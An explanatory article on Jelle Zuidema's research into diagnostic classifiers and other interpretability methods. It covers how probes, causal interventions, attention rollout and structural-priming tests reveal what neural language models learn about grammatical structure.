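# Jelle Zuidema on diagnostic probing and whether language models understand

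## Who is Jelle Zuidema, and what is a diagnostic classifier?

Willem Zuidema, known as Jelle, is associate professor of natural language processing and explainable AI at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) of the University of Amsterdam. He studies what neural networks learn about language and develops methods for finding out, including the diagnostic classifier, a small model trained to extract a chosen piece of information from another network's internal numbers. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema introduced it in *Diagnostic Classifiers* (2016), and most researchers now call it a probe. The work bears on the wider dispute over whether language models understand language, because it examines how a network reaches an answer as well as whether the answer is right.

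Zuidema studied the evolution of language before he turned to neural networks. His Edinburgh doctorate, *The Major Transitions in the Evolution of Language* (2005), used mathematical models from biology and linguistics to study how three features of human language could have spread through a population where they were at first rare. Two of them, meanings composed from parts and phrases nested inside phrases, are also the subject of his first work on probing. Zuidema says he published on neural parsing, which uses networks to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, as early as 2008. In 2015 he and Phong Le presented a tree-shaped network now known as the TreeLSTM, at the same time as groups from Stanford and Montreal. He leads InDeep, a consortium of five Dutch universities for interpreting networks that process text and sound. InterpretingDL's *InDeep* page lists a budget of 2 million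 euros from the Dutch research council NWO and a planned run from mid-2021 to mid-2026. He also speaks to general audiences. WeesperNieuws' *Weesper AI-onderzoeker Jelle Zuidema te gast bij Science Café Weesp* (2026) announced that on 27 October 2026 he would give a talk in Weesp, where he lives, on how AI works.

### Networks and hidden states

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, using layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training sets the weights by starting from random values, comparing the network's output with the right answer on many examples, and shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Words enter the network as lists of numbers called vectors, which training usually adjusts along with the weights. A language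 model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around or before them.

A recurrent network takes in a sentence one word at a time. After each word it computes a new hidden state, the list of numbers it holds internally at that point, from the current word and the previous hidden state. In the simplest version the rule is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for word number $t$, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and the function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Whatever the network retains of the sentence so far has to fit into $h_t$. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a more elaborate version with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and that set how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite.

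Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, process words in parallel rather than keeping a running state of this kind. Each position can use information directly from other positions through attention weights, and each layer produces a hidden state for every word. Probes also work on these hidden states, which is one reason the method has stayed in use longer than the networks it was made for.

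Trained neural networks are hard to interpret because their weights have no individual meaning. In *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, a doctoral thesis that Zuidema co-supervised, Hupkes (2020) contrasts them with older, symbolic models of grammar, in which a parameter might be the probability that a given word has more than one dependent to its left. In a neural network, a unit can serve several purposes, and a piece of information can be spread over many units.

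### A question about nesting

Phrases in human language nest inside one another. The meaning of "natural language research paper" combines the meaning of "natural language" with that of "research paper", and each of those combines the meanings of single words. Symbolic models handle this easily, with explicit rules and a memory for unfinished phrases. Hupkes observes that the brain has no obvious means of representing rules or symbols, and a recurrent network has none either. Linguists and cognitive scientists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether such a network could compute the meaning of nested phrases.

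Mathematicians had shown that even simple recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, and researchers had built small ones by hand that processed nested sequences. This did not settle the argument, because these solutions depended on unrealistically high numerical precision, and the existence of a good set of weights does not mean that training will find it. So Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema trained networks on a simplified version of the problem and examined the results. They expanded the study into a journal article, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2018).

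Their test language, which Veldhoen had designed for a master's thesis, consists of bracketed sums. Its 25 words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the operators plus and minus, and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its value. Minus makes the nesting matter, since (5 − (2 + 1)) is 2 while ((5 − 2) + 1) is 4. The language has no ambiguity or idioms, and for any procedure that solves the sums, a researcher can write down exactly which number it holds at each step.

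The authors measured an expression's length by how many numbers it contained. They trained the networks on 3,000 expressions each of lengths 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 and tested them on every length from 1 to 9, so lengths 3, 6, 8 and 9 were new to them.

### A network that gets the tree for free

Both papers begin with tree-shaped networks. For each expression, an ordinary symbolic procedure assembles a network in the shape of the expression's own tree, so the nesting comes from outside. What the network has to learn is a single composition function, which it applies at every node. The function takes the vectors for a left part, an operator and a right part and returns one vector for the whole:

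$$p = \tanh(W \cdot [x_1; x_2; x_3] + b)$$

Each network was trained to output whether the left of two expressions was smaller than, equal to or larger than the right one. Of the eight tree networks in the 2018 article, six reached an accuracy between 0.98 and 0.99, and two never did better than chance.

The vectors had only two numbers each, so the authors could plot every step on a plane. They describe the solution as "project, sum and squash". $W$ splits into three blocks, one for each input. The left block projects the number words, which start out in no apparent order, onto a line, and the right block projects them onto another line almost perpendicular to it. The third block projects plus and minus to points roughly opposite each other. The network then sums the three projections and the constant $b$, which brings the result close to one axis for addition and the other for subtraction.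 One coordinate is then outside the permitted range, and tanh squashes it back to about 1 while barely changing the other.

All additions thus end up on one straight line and all subtractions on another. When such a result becomes the input to a larger sum, $W$ maps it onto the same two perpendicular lines as a single number word. The output of one step can therefore serve as input to the next, in principle to any depth, although small errors accumulate in deep trees. This explanation is about as complete as one could ask for. Its weakness is that the network is given the tree, while a person listening to a sentence has to work out the structure.

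### Recurrent networks on the same sums

A recurrent network receives an expression as a sequence of words, with each bracket counted as a word, and gets no tree. An expression with nine numbers is a sequence of 33 symbols. The authors trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with a hidden state of 15 numbers. A linear output layer read the answer from the final hidden state. The only training signal was how far this answer was from the true value, so the networks got no feedback on intermediate steps. They are not language models in the sense used here, because they never predicted a word.

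Three of the simple networks failed even on sums with three numbers, and the authors could not tell whether the other 17 had learned anything about structure. Most of the GRUs did well, and their error grew slowly with length. Hupkes, who repeated the experiment with another kind of gated network, the LSTM, found no jump in error at the lengths left out of training. A network that had only memorised patterns for particular lengths would presumably have done worse on lengths it had not seen.

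However, GRUs performed much better on left-branching sums such as (((4 − 1) + 2) − 3), where the brackets all open at the start, than on right-branching ones such as (4 − (1 + (2 − 3))), where they all close at the end.

### Two ways to do the sum

To investigate how a GRU gets the answer, the authors described two procedures that solve any expression in a single pass from left to right. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. When a new bracket opens, it puts the current subtotal and the pending operator on a stack (a pile from which the last item added comes off first) and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it takes both back and combines them with the bracket's value.

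The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. To do this, it tracks whether the next number counts as positive or negative, which the authors call the mode. A minus flips the mode, and a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

For (5 − (2 + 1)) the two procedures hold these values after each symbol:

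| Symbol | ( | 5 | − | ( | 2 | + | 1 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: subtotal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative: running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative: mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | + |

The two procedures do not differ up to the minus sign. At the second opening bracket, the recursive procedure stores the 5 and resets its total to 0, then adds 2 and 1 to get 3. At the first closing bracket, it retrieves the 5 and the minus sign and calculates 5 − 3 = 2. The cumulative procedure in effect rewrites the expression as 5 − 2 − 1. It is still in minus mode when it reaches the 2, so it subtracts 2 to get 3. The plus sign inside the bracket does not change the mode, so it then subtracts 1 to get 2.

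Both procedures must end on 2, so nobody could tell from the network's answers which one it uses. But the procedures differ at four of the nine steps, and the hidden state at those steps might reveal which one the network is following.

### The diagnostic classifier

The authors first inspected the hidden units by eye. In the best GRU, two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode flipped, but one of them hardly influenced the output, and other units seemed to do several things at once. Even in a network this small, inspection gave hints but no firm conclusions, and it could only detect information held in a single unit.

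The diagnostic classifier turns the procedure around and begins with a hypothesis. Take a trained network and freeze its weights. Run it over a set of expressions and record the hidden state $h_t$ after every symbol. For the same symbols, write down the values $z_t$ that the hypothesis yields, for instance the cumulative row of the table. Then fit a simple function from one to the other:

$$\hat{z}_t = w \cdot h_t + c$$

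Here $w$ is a list of 15 weights, one for each hidden unit, and $c$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $c$ so that the estimates $\hat{z}_t$ are as close as possible to the $z_t$, with the same $w$ and $c$ for every symbol of every expression. The score measures how well the estimates match the $z_t$ on expressions not used in the fitting. For a variable with two values, such as the mode, the probe predicts one of the two, and the score is the fraction of correct predictions.

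The probe receives neither the symbols nor the earlier hidden states, so if it recovers the running total after the seventh symbol, the information must have been in $h_7$. The authors kept the function linear because a more powerful model might calculate the total from other information in the hidden state instead of reading out a value already there. A linear form was also reasonable because the network's own output layer is linear.

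A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since the information may be present in another form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), for example, linear probes did poorly at predicting the intermediate results of a language model's step-by-step arithmetic, while two other kinds of probe reached about 92 percent.

ILLC's *Our research* page credits two other papers from around 2016, by Adi and colleagues and by Alain and Bengio, with very similar proposals, and says that the now usual term "probing" follows Alain and Bengio's usage. The Amsterdam version differs in how much of a hypothesis it tests. Researchers can probe for a single feature, such as the length of a sentence, but also for every intermediate value of a complete procedure.

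### What the probes found

The results fit the cumulative strategy much better than the recursive one. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative running total (1 would be perfect). For the recursive subtotal, the correlation was 0.52. It was probably that high partly because the two strategies often give the same number, as they do at five of the nine steps in the table. Probes for the mode were right 98 to 100 percent of the time for expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 percent of the time for those with nine.

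Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU's strategy roughly approximates the cumulative one, and that a fully recursive strategy with a stack of subtotals is unlikely. Besides the fit, they had evidence that the GRUs generalized to longer sums but got slightly worse with length. This would be expected of a network that keeps a running total, which takes less memory than a stack of stored numbers.

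The match has a flaw, which the authors interpreted differently in the two papers. Probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching sums and badly on right-branching ones. In 2016 the authors found this unsurprising, because left-branching sums can be worked through locally, without much to remember. By 2018 they had noticed that the cumulative strategy, as they had written it, implies that right-branching sums should be easier. The procedure keeps returning to its stack of modes in a left-branching sum, whereas in a right-branching sum the brackets close only after the last number, when the stack no longer matters.

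Hupkes later proposed a revised hypothesis in which the network stores something only when a bracket follows a minus. Left-branching sums would then need almost no memory, which is consistent with how easy they are for the networks. To test this, Hupkes trained probes to detect whether the current symbol is within the scope of a minus, and found that virtually all the gated networks represented this information. In the best GRU and the best LSTM, one of the 15 units was enough to predict it almost perfectly.

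This leaves open why right-branching sums are so hard. One possible reason is that the sign of each number depends on how many minuses come before it, as in (a − (b − (c − d))), which equals a − b + c − d. Missing one sign flip gives every later number the wrong sign. In a left-branching sum, a number's sign depends only on the operator directly before it.

The timing also differs. The running total in the table jumps and often stays the same for several symbols, whereas the values read from the GRU change slightly at every step. The network seems to take in information more gradually than any procedure made of discrete instructions. The experiment ranks only two hypotheses, and an untested third might fit better than both.

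The result has limited implications for language. The network had 15 hidden units and a vocabulary of 25 words, and it trained on a task with one exact answer per expression. The authors chose that task to exclude ambiguity, irregular forms and idioms, which language models constantly have to handle. A good fit also shows only that the running total can be read from the hidden state. Testing whether the network uses that total to produce its answer requires a different kind of experiment. Still, Hupkes concluded more generally that a network can behave as though it grasped hierarchical structure without carrying out the steps that many people assume this involves.

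### The same question in later networks

Researchers have since run similar tests on real language models. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave sums with three numbers and two operators to LLaMA 3.2-3B, a transformer from Meta with about three billion weights. For 2 + 3 × 3, they looked for the intermediate result, 9, as well as the answer, 11. Linear probes could read such intermediate results from the hidden states. Another technique translates each layer's hidden state directly into candidate words, and the intermediate result was the top candidate in about 64 percent of cases. They analysed only the 4,401 of 8,547 sums that the model had answered correctly. They also did not test the intermediate result against a rival such as a running total, so their results do not show which of the two Amsterdam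 strategies the model resembles.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses a more careful design that includes control probes. Linear probes recovered an intermediate difference from the hidden state at one position in the input and the final number from the hidden state at a later one. When the positions were swapped, the probes did worse than always guessing the average. This makes it unlikely that the probes could extract any number from any position.

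Bracketed arithmetic also remains a test for new designs. *DeltaProduct* (2025) uses it to evaluate a recent family of recurrent networks. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), Ito, Puri and colleagues at IBM designed a transformer with only 280 adjustable numbers for logical expressions. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, it evaluates deeper ones without error, and the same design does so for modular arithmetic. Its method is close to the recursive strategy. Each pass replaces the innermost brackets with their values, until one value is left. But the designers built bracket counting into the network. In that respect it resembles the tree-shaped networks of 2016 more than the GRU, which had to learn from the final answers alone that brackets mattered.

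## Does a network use the information that a probe finds in it?

The running total that a probe reads from a hidden state may be a by-product that the network never uses. Or the hidden state may contain only something simpler, such as the identity of the current word, and the probe may have learned from its training examples to infer the right label from it. A high score would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network did.

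Networks can carry information that is no use for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recognised the tense of new sentences about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For one network design, probes scored 82.8 percent after this training and 82.9 percent after training on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors, probes for tense scored only 60 to 63 percent, even with ordinary training data.

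### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Suppose the probe has to label every word in a text with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. The matching control task uses the same words and tags but gives each word a random tag. If "cat" gets the tag for prepositions, it keeps that tag in every sentence. The network was not trained on these pairings, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

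They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate but could memorise far more. This supports the Amsterdam group's choice of linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4), possibly because individual words are harder to identify there.

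Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they do not resemble language, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag in a control task, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control task ranked one kind of probe as the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

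Researchers still use the idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists it among the standard checks. The better recent versions design the control around the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

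However, no control task can show that the network uses what the probe found. Ravichander and colleagues used different words in their probes' training and test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words, but they still recovered information that was useless for the task. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude that probes should only be used to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. Confirming a hypothesis takes further work, usually a causal intervention, in which researchers change something inside the network and observe how its output changes. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label data for.

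### Nudging a language model towards the right verb

The Amsterdam group had tried such an intervention years earlier, when recurrent networks were still common. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a language model tracks whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "The average of estimates of the 10 economists polled puts", the verb has to agree with "average" despite the two plural nouns in between, which linguists call attractors. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained by other researchers. It got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

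The probes were trained to predict the verb's number from the network's internal state after each word. In the upper layer, a probe on the memory cell (the part of an LSTM that carries information over longer spans) was right 91 percent of the time for sentences the model got right, and 65 percent for those it got wrong. In the sentences it got wrong, probes did worse than chance after an attractor. But they were already less accurate at the subject than in the other sentences, before any attractor appeared, so the model seems to have stored the number badly from the start.

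Probes trained at the subject did poorly when tested on later words, while a probe trained on one word between the subject and the verb also worked on the others. The network apparently stores the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb.

For the intervention, the authors stopped the network just after the subject and applied the probe. They measured the error $E$ between the probe's prediction and the correct number, and shifted the hidden state $h$ a little in the direction that reduced the error:

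$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

They did the same to the memory cell, in both layers, and let the network process the rest of the sentence without further changes. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense variants made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The change reversed that order, mainly by making "suggest" less likely.

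This is good evidence that the probes had found something the network uses, since a small change at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later. Nudging does not produce a better language model, because somebody has to supply the right answer each time. The numbers are also small, with a gain of three of the 41 ordinary sentences and about 18 of the 369 nonsense variants. A comparison with an equally large nudge in a random direction would have made the case stronger, but the paper does not include one.

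### From attention weights to input words

Transformers seem to offer a more direct view of what a network uses, because anyone can inspect their attention weights. For each word, an attention head computes three vectors from its hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The weight from word $i$ to word $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

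Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the softmax function turns the scores for each word into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies the value vector of every word by its weight and adds up the results. A layer has several heads working in parallel.

In the first layer, it is reasonable to treat these attention weights as a form of feature attribution, a method that scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In higher layers, the hidden state at each position is already a mixture of many words, so a large weight on the position of "key" no longer means that a lot of the information comes from the word "key". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input.

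Both start by correcting for the residual connection, a shortcut that adds each word's old hidden state to the result of the attention step. They average the weights over all heads to get one table $W$ per layer, and then average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents each word keeping its own information:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these corrected tables across layers. Each entry in the result is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input word to a position in the higher layer, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

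Take a sentence of two words and a network of two layers. In layer 1, the first word has attention weights (0.8, 0.2) and the second (0.4, 0.6). In layer 2, all the weights are 0.5. After the correction, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 1, and (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) in layer 2. Rollout then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0.275 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

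The top left entry, for instance, is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The raw weights in layer 2 suggest that both positions draw equally on both words, but each position still draws mostly on its own word according to the rollout estimate.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between a position in a higher layer and an input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first position can receive 0.75 from the first word by one path and 0.2 by the other, or 0.95 in total. It can receive 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 from the second word. These values need not sum to 1, because the calculation runs separately for each input word. The calculation is slow for long texts, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its comparisons.

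Abnar and Zuidema tested the attention scores on a small six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then checked whether the scores ranked the words in the same order as these changes did. The table gives the correlations, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

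| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was the better guide in the first layer but a poor one in later layers. The result was similar but weaker when the comparison was with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. In the last layer, the correlations with the gradient were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

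The advantage almost vanished on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that classified sentences as positive or negative. None of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14 with the gradients. The authors warned that they had made many simplifying assumptions. They also warned that, without a correction, both methods would favour the start of the text in models that use only earlier words, such as GPT models.

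Later work challenged the equal weighting of attention and the residual connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each new hidden state came from other words and found a share well below the half that equal weighting implies. Rollout and flow also leave out the feed-forward block, a small network in every layer that processes each position separately after the attention step. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which includes this block. The method sets one word's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much another word's hidden state changes at the end of the layer. In tests on grammatical agreement, it identified the decisive word better than rollout did, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

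### Swapping parts between two runs

Attribution scores show where information comes from, but they don't identify the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. To find those parts, researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and check whether the network's final output changes.

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues used this technique on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Their inputs were 5,083 sentence openings such as "The nurse said that". The model tends to continue this one with "she", and the same opening about a doctor with "he". The contrasting input replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman". A head matters to the bias if swapping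 its output between the two runs changes the relative probabilities of "he" and "she".

Zuidema and his co-authors compared three ways of selecting heads. The first tests each head separately. The second removes connections between components for as long as the behaviour survives. The third, which they developed, learns a weight for every head at once, to change the pronoun as much as possible with as few heads as possible. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, most of them in the later layers. An earlier study with different sentences had found heads in the middle layers, so the result depends on the data.

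They then retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences, the original model preferred the more stereotypical sentence 58 percent of the time. Retraining the heads from the third method lowered this to 55 percent; 50 percent would mean no preference. Retraining ten random heads made practically no difference. This comparison makes the result convincing, because retraining any ten heads might have worked equally well.

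On another test, WinoBias, retraining the selected heads worked no better than retraining the random ones, and neither improved the result significantly. Different forms of bias may depend on different components. Retraining also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Retraining ten heads raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by about 17 percent, and retraining the whole model raised it by 44 percent.

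Zuidema and others combined probes and swaps in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024). In fast speech, "clean pan" often sounds like "cleam pan" because the speaker is already closing the lips for the p, but listeners still hear "clean". The study tested whether Wav2Vec2, a transformer that turns sound into letters, also undoes the change. Wav2Vec2 wrote the intended consonant in 36 of 48 recordings where the next sound could have caused the change, as in "cleam pan", and in 19 of 48 where it could not, as in "cleam spoon". The model therefore responds to the following sound, but something else, probably knowledge of which words exist, must also play a part.

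The researchers trained linear probes on other recordings to tell n from m, and applied them to each of the network's 12 layers. When Wav2Vec2 output "clean", the probes classified the sound as m in the early and middle layers and as n in the last ones. When it output "cleam", they classified the sound as m in every layer. So the correction seems to happen late, but the probes could not show what triggers it.

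To find the trigger, the researchers compared two recordings. The network had transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet", but left "thim leaflet" as it was. They ran the network on "thim leaflet" again, replacing the output of one component at a time with its output for "thim packet". Replacing the output of a single early feed-forward block around the l of "leaflet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". Doing so throughout "leaflet" had no greater effect, so the cue in this example was one sound rather than the whole word. In later layers, only replacements within "thim" worked, presumably because the cue had already moved there. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, appear to have carried it.

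The feed-forward blocks behaved the same way in several other examples, but the relevant heads varied, so the authors did not claim to have found a single mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe a related weakness in studies that trace a behaviour to a set of components. The set may reproduce the network's average behaviour on a task quite well but may still match it poorly on individual inputs.

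### Fifty training runs

Nearly all of these findings come from one trained copy of a network, and another copy might have worked differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which Zuidema co-authored, examined this with 50 training runs of Pythia, an openly available family of language models. Ten runs were done at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and in how the training data was shuffled and grouped.

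The researchers trained probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and sentiment, on hidden states from many points in training. They penalised complex probes to limit how much a probe could learn by itself. The scores were very similar across runs of the same size, and they changed in almost the same way during training at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Most of the linguistic information appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

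Two of the ten largest models went wrong during training and performed clearly worse than the rest. Answers to individual questions were much less stable than the probe scores. On multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers to the same question. The agreement between their answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

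The information that a probe can read from a hidden state thus seems to depend little on random differences between training runs, at least in models of this size, which are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues did not repeat any causal interventions across the runs, but suggested using the models to study how particular mechanisms form. It is still unknown whether GPT-2, if trained again, would have its gender bias in the same attention heads.

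## Do language models process language as people do?

Probes and causal interventions can show how a network handles language, but not whether people handle it the same way. A model is cognitively plausible to the degree that people could process language as it does. Three claims about a model are easily confused. It may produce human-like output, for instance by favouring the same sentences as people. It may have human-like internal representations, so that sentences or sounds that are alike for people are also alike inside the network. Or it may explain human language, if its workings account for how people learn and speak. A model can give human-like answers without reaching them as people do. The GRU that solved bracketed sums came close to the correct answers by keeping a running total, whereas most people would probably work out each bracket separately.

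### Structural priming

English speakers can describe a gift with a double object ("The girl gave the boy the ball") or a prepositional object ("The girl gave the ball to the boy"). Someone who has just heard one of these structures is more likely to use it for a different event, such as a baker giving a lady a cake. Psychologists call this tendency structural priming. It also occurs after nonsense such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk", which suggests that people represent a sentence's structure partly independently of its words and meaning.

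Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. The idea came from Sinclair, while Zuidema's part was guidance and support, according to Jumelet's thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). They measured how much more probable a target sentence becomes when the sentence before it has the same structure:

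$$\text{PE}(X) = \log p(t_X \mid s_X) - \log p(t_X \mid s_Y)$$

Here $t_X$ is a target with structure $X$, $s_X$ is a preceding sentence (the prime) with the same structure, and $s_Y$ is a prime with the alternative structure. If the target has a log-probability of −30 after the matching prime and −32 after the other, the effect is 2, which means the target is about seven times as probable after the matching prime as after the other. Transformers showed priming, and the effect was stronger after several primes than after one. It was also stronger when the prime and target shared words or had related meanings. But one structure was often much easier to prime than the other.

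Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, examined this imbalance in GPT-2 and in several models with about seven billion weights, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The basic test used 15,000 prime-target pairs with no shared words or related meanings. Only 26 to 38 percent of the sentences showed priming in both directions. In people, the effect is generally positive for both structures and tends to be larger for the prepositional one, whereas Llama 2 showed much more priming for the double object. The imbalance was smallest in GPT-2, the oldest model, and largest in the chat version of Llama 2.

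Part of this imbalance comes from the measure. Both versions of the target begin with the same words, "The baker gave the", so any prime that makes this opening more probable raises the measured effect for one structure and lowers it for the other by the same amount. When the researchers counted only the words after this point, the correlation between the two effects in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52 but did not disappear, so some of the imbalance was real.

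As in people, a rarer or more surprising prime had a stronger effect in the models. "Gave" usually takes a double object, for example, so it primes more strongly when it appears with "to". One influential theory holds that people adjust their expectations in proportion to how surprised they were, and a network trained on prediction errors might develop a similar pattern. But repeating a preposition strongly boosted priming in the models, while structural priming in people does not depend on repeated function words.

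Both studies test only the models' output, the probabilities they assign to words, so they give only indirect evidence of human-like representations. The result for prepositions weakens that evidence, because a model that relies on a repeated "to" may reach a human-looking preference with less abstract knowledge of structure than a person has.

### One sentence or two?

The most common test of a model's grammar uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them grammatical. In 2025, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, including Zuidema, published BLiMP-NL, a Dutch collection with 84 types of pair covering 22 grammatical phenomena. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Romanian, each type has ten handwritten pairs and 90 that Suijkerbuijk's team generated semi-automatically and then checked. For 756 of the handwritten pairs, native speakers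 also rated single sentences on a seven-point scale, and the team recorded reading times.

A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues used such comparisons in a 2024 article in *PNAS* to argue that language models agree with people about key grammatical constructions. Zuidema draws on BLiMP-NL to argue that score differences within pairs are the wrong measure of grammatical judgement. A speaker can judge one sentence without seeing an alternative, as the Dutch participants did. Consider two pairs with invented log-probabilities:

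| | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| Pair B | −35 | −38 | 3 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and gets a perfect score. But the good sentence in pair B (−35) is much less probable than the bad sentence in pair A (−24), so no single threshold separates the good sentences from the bad ones. A model can therefore score perfectly on pairs even if its probabilities don't show whether a sentence by itself is good.

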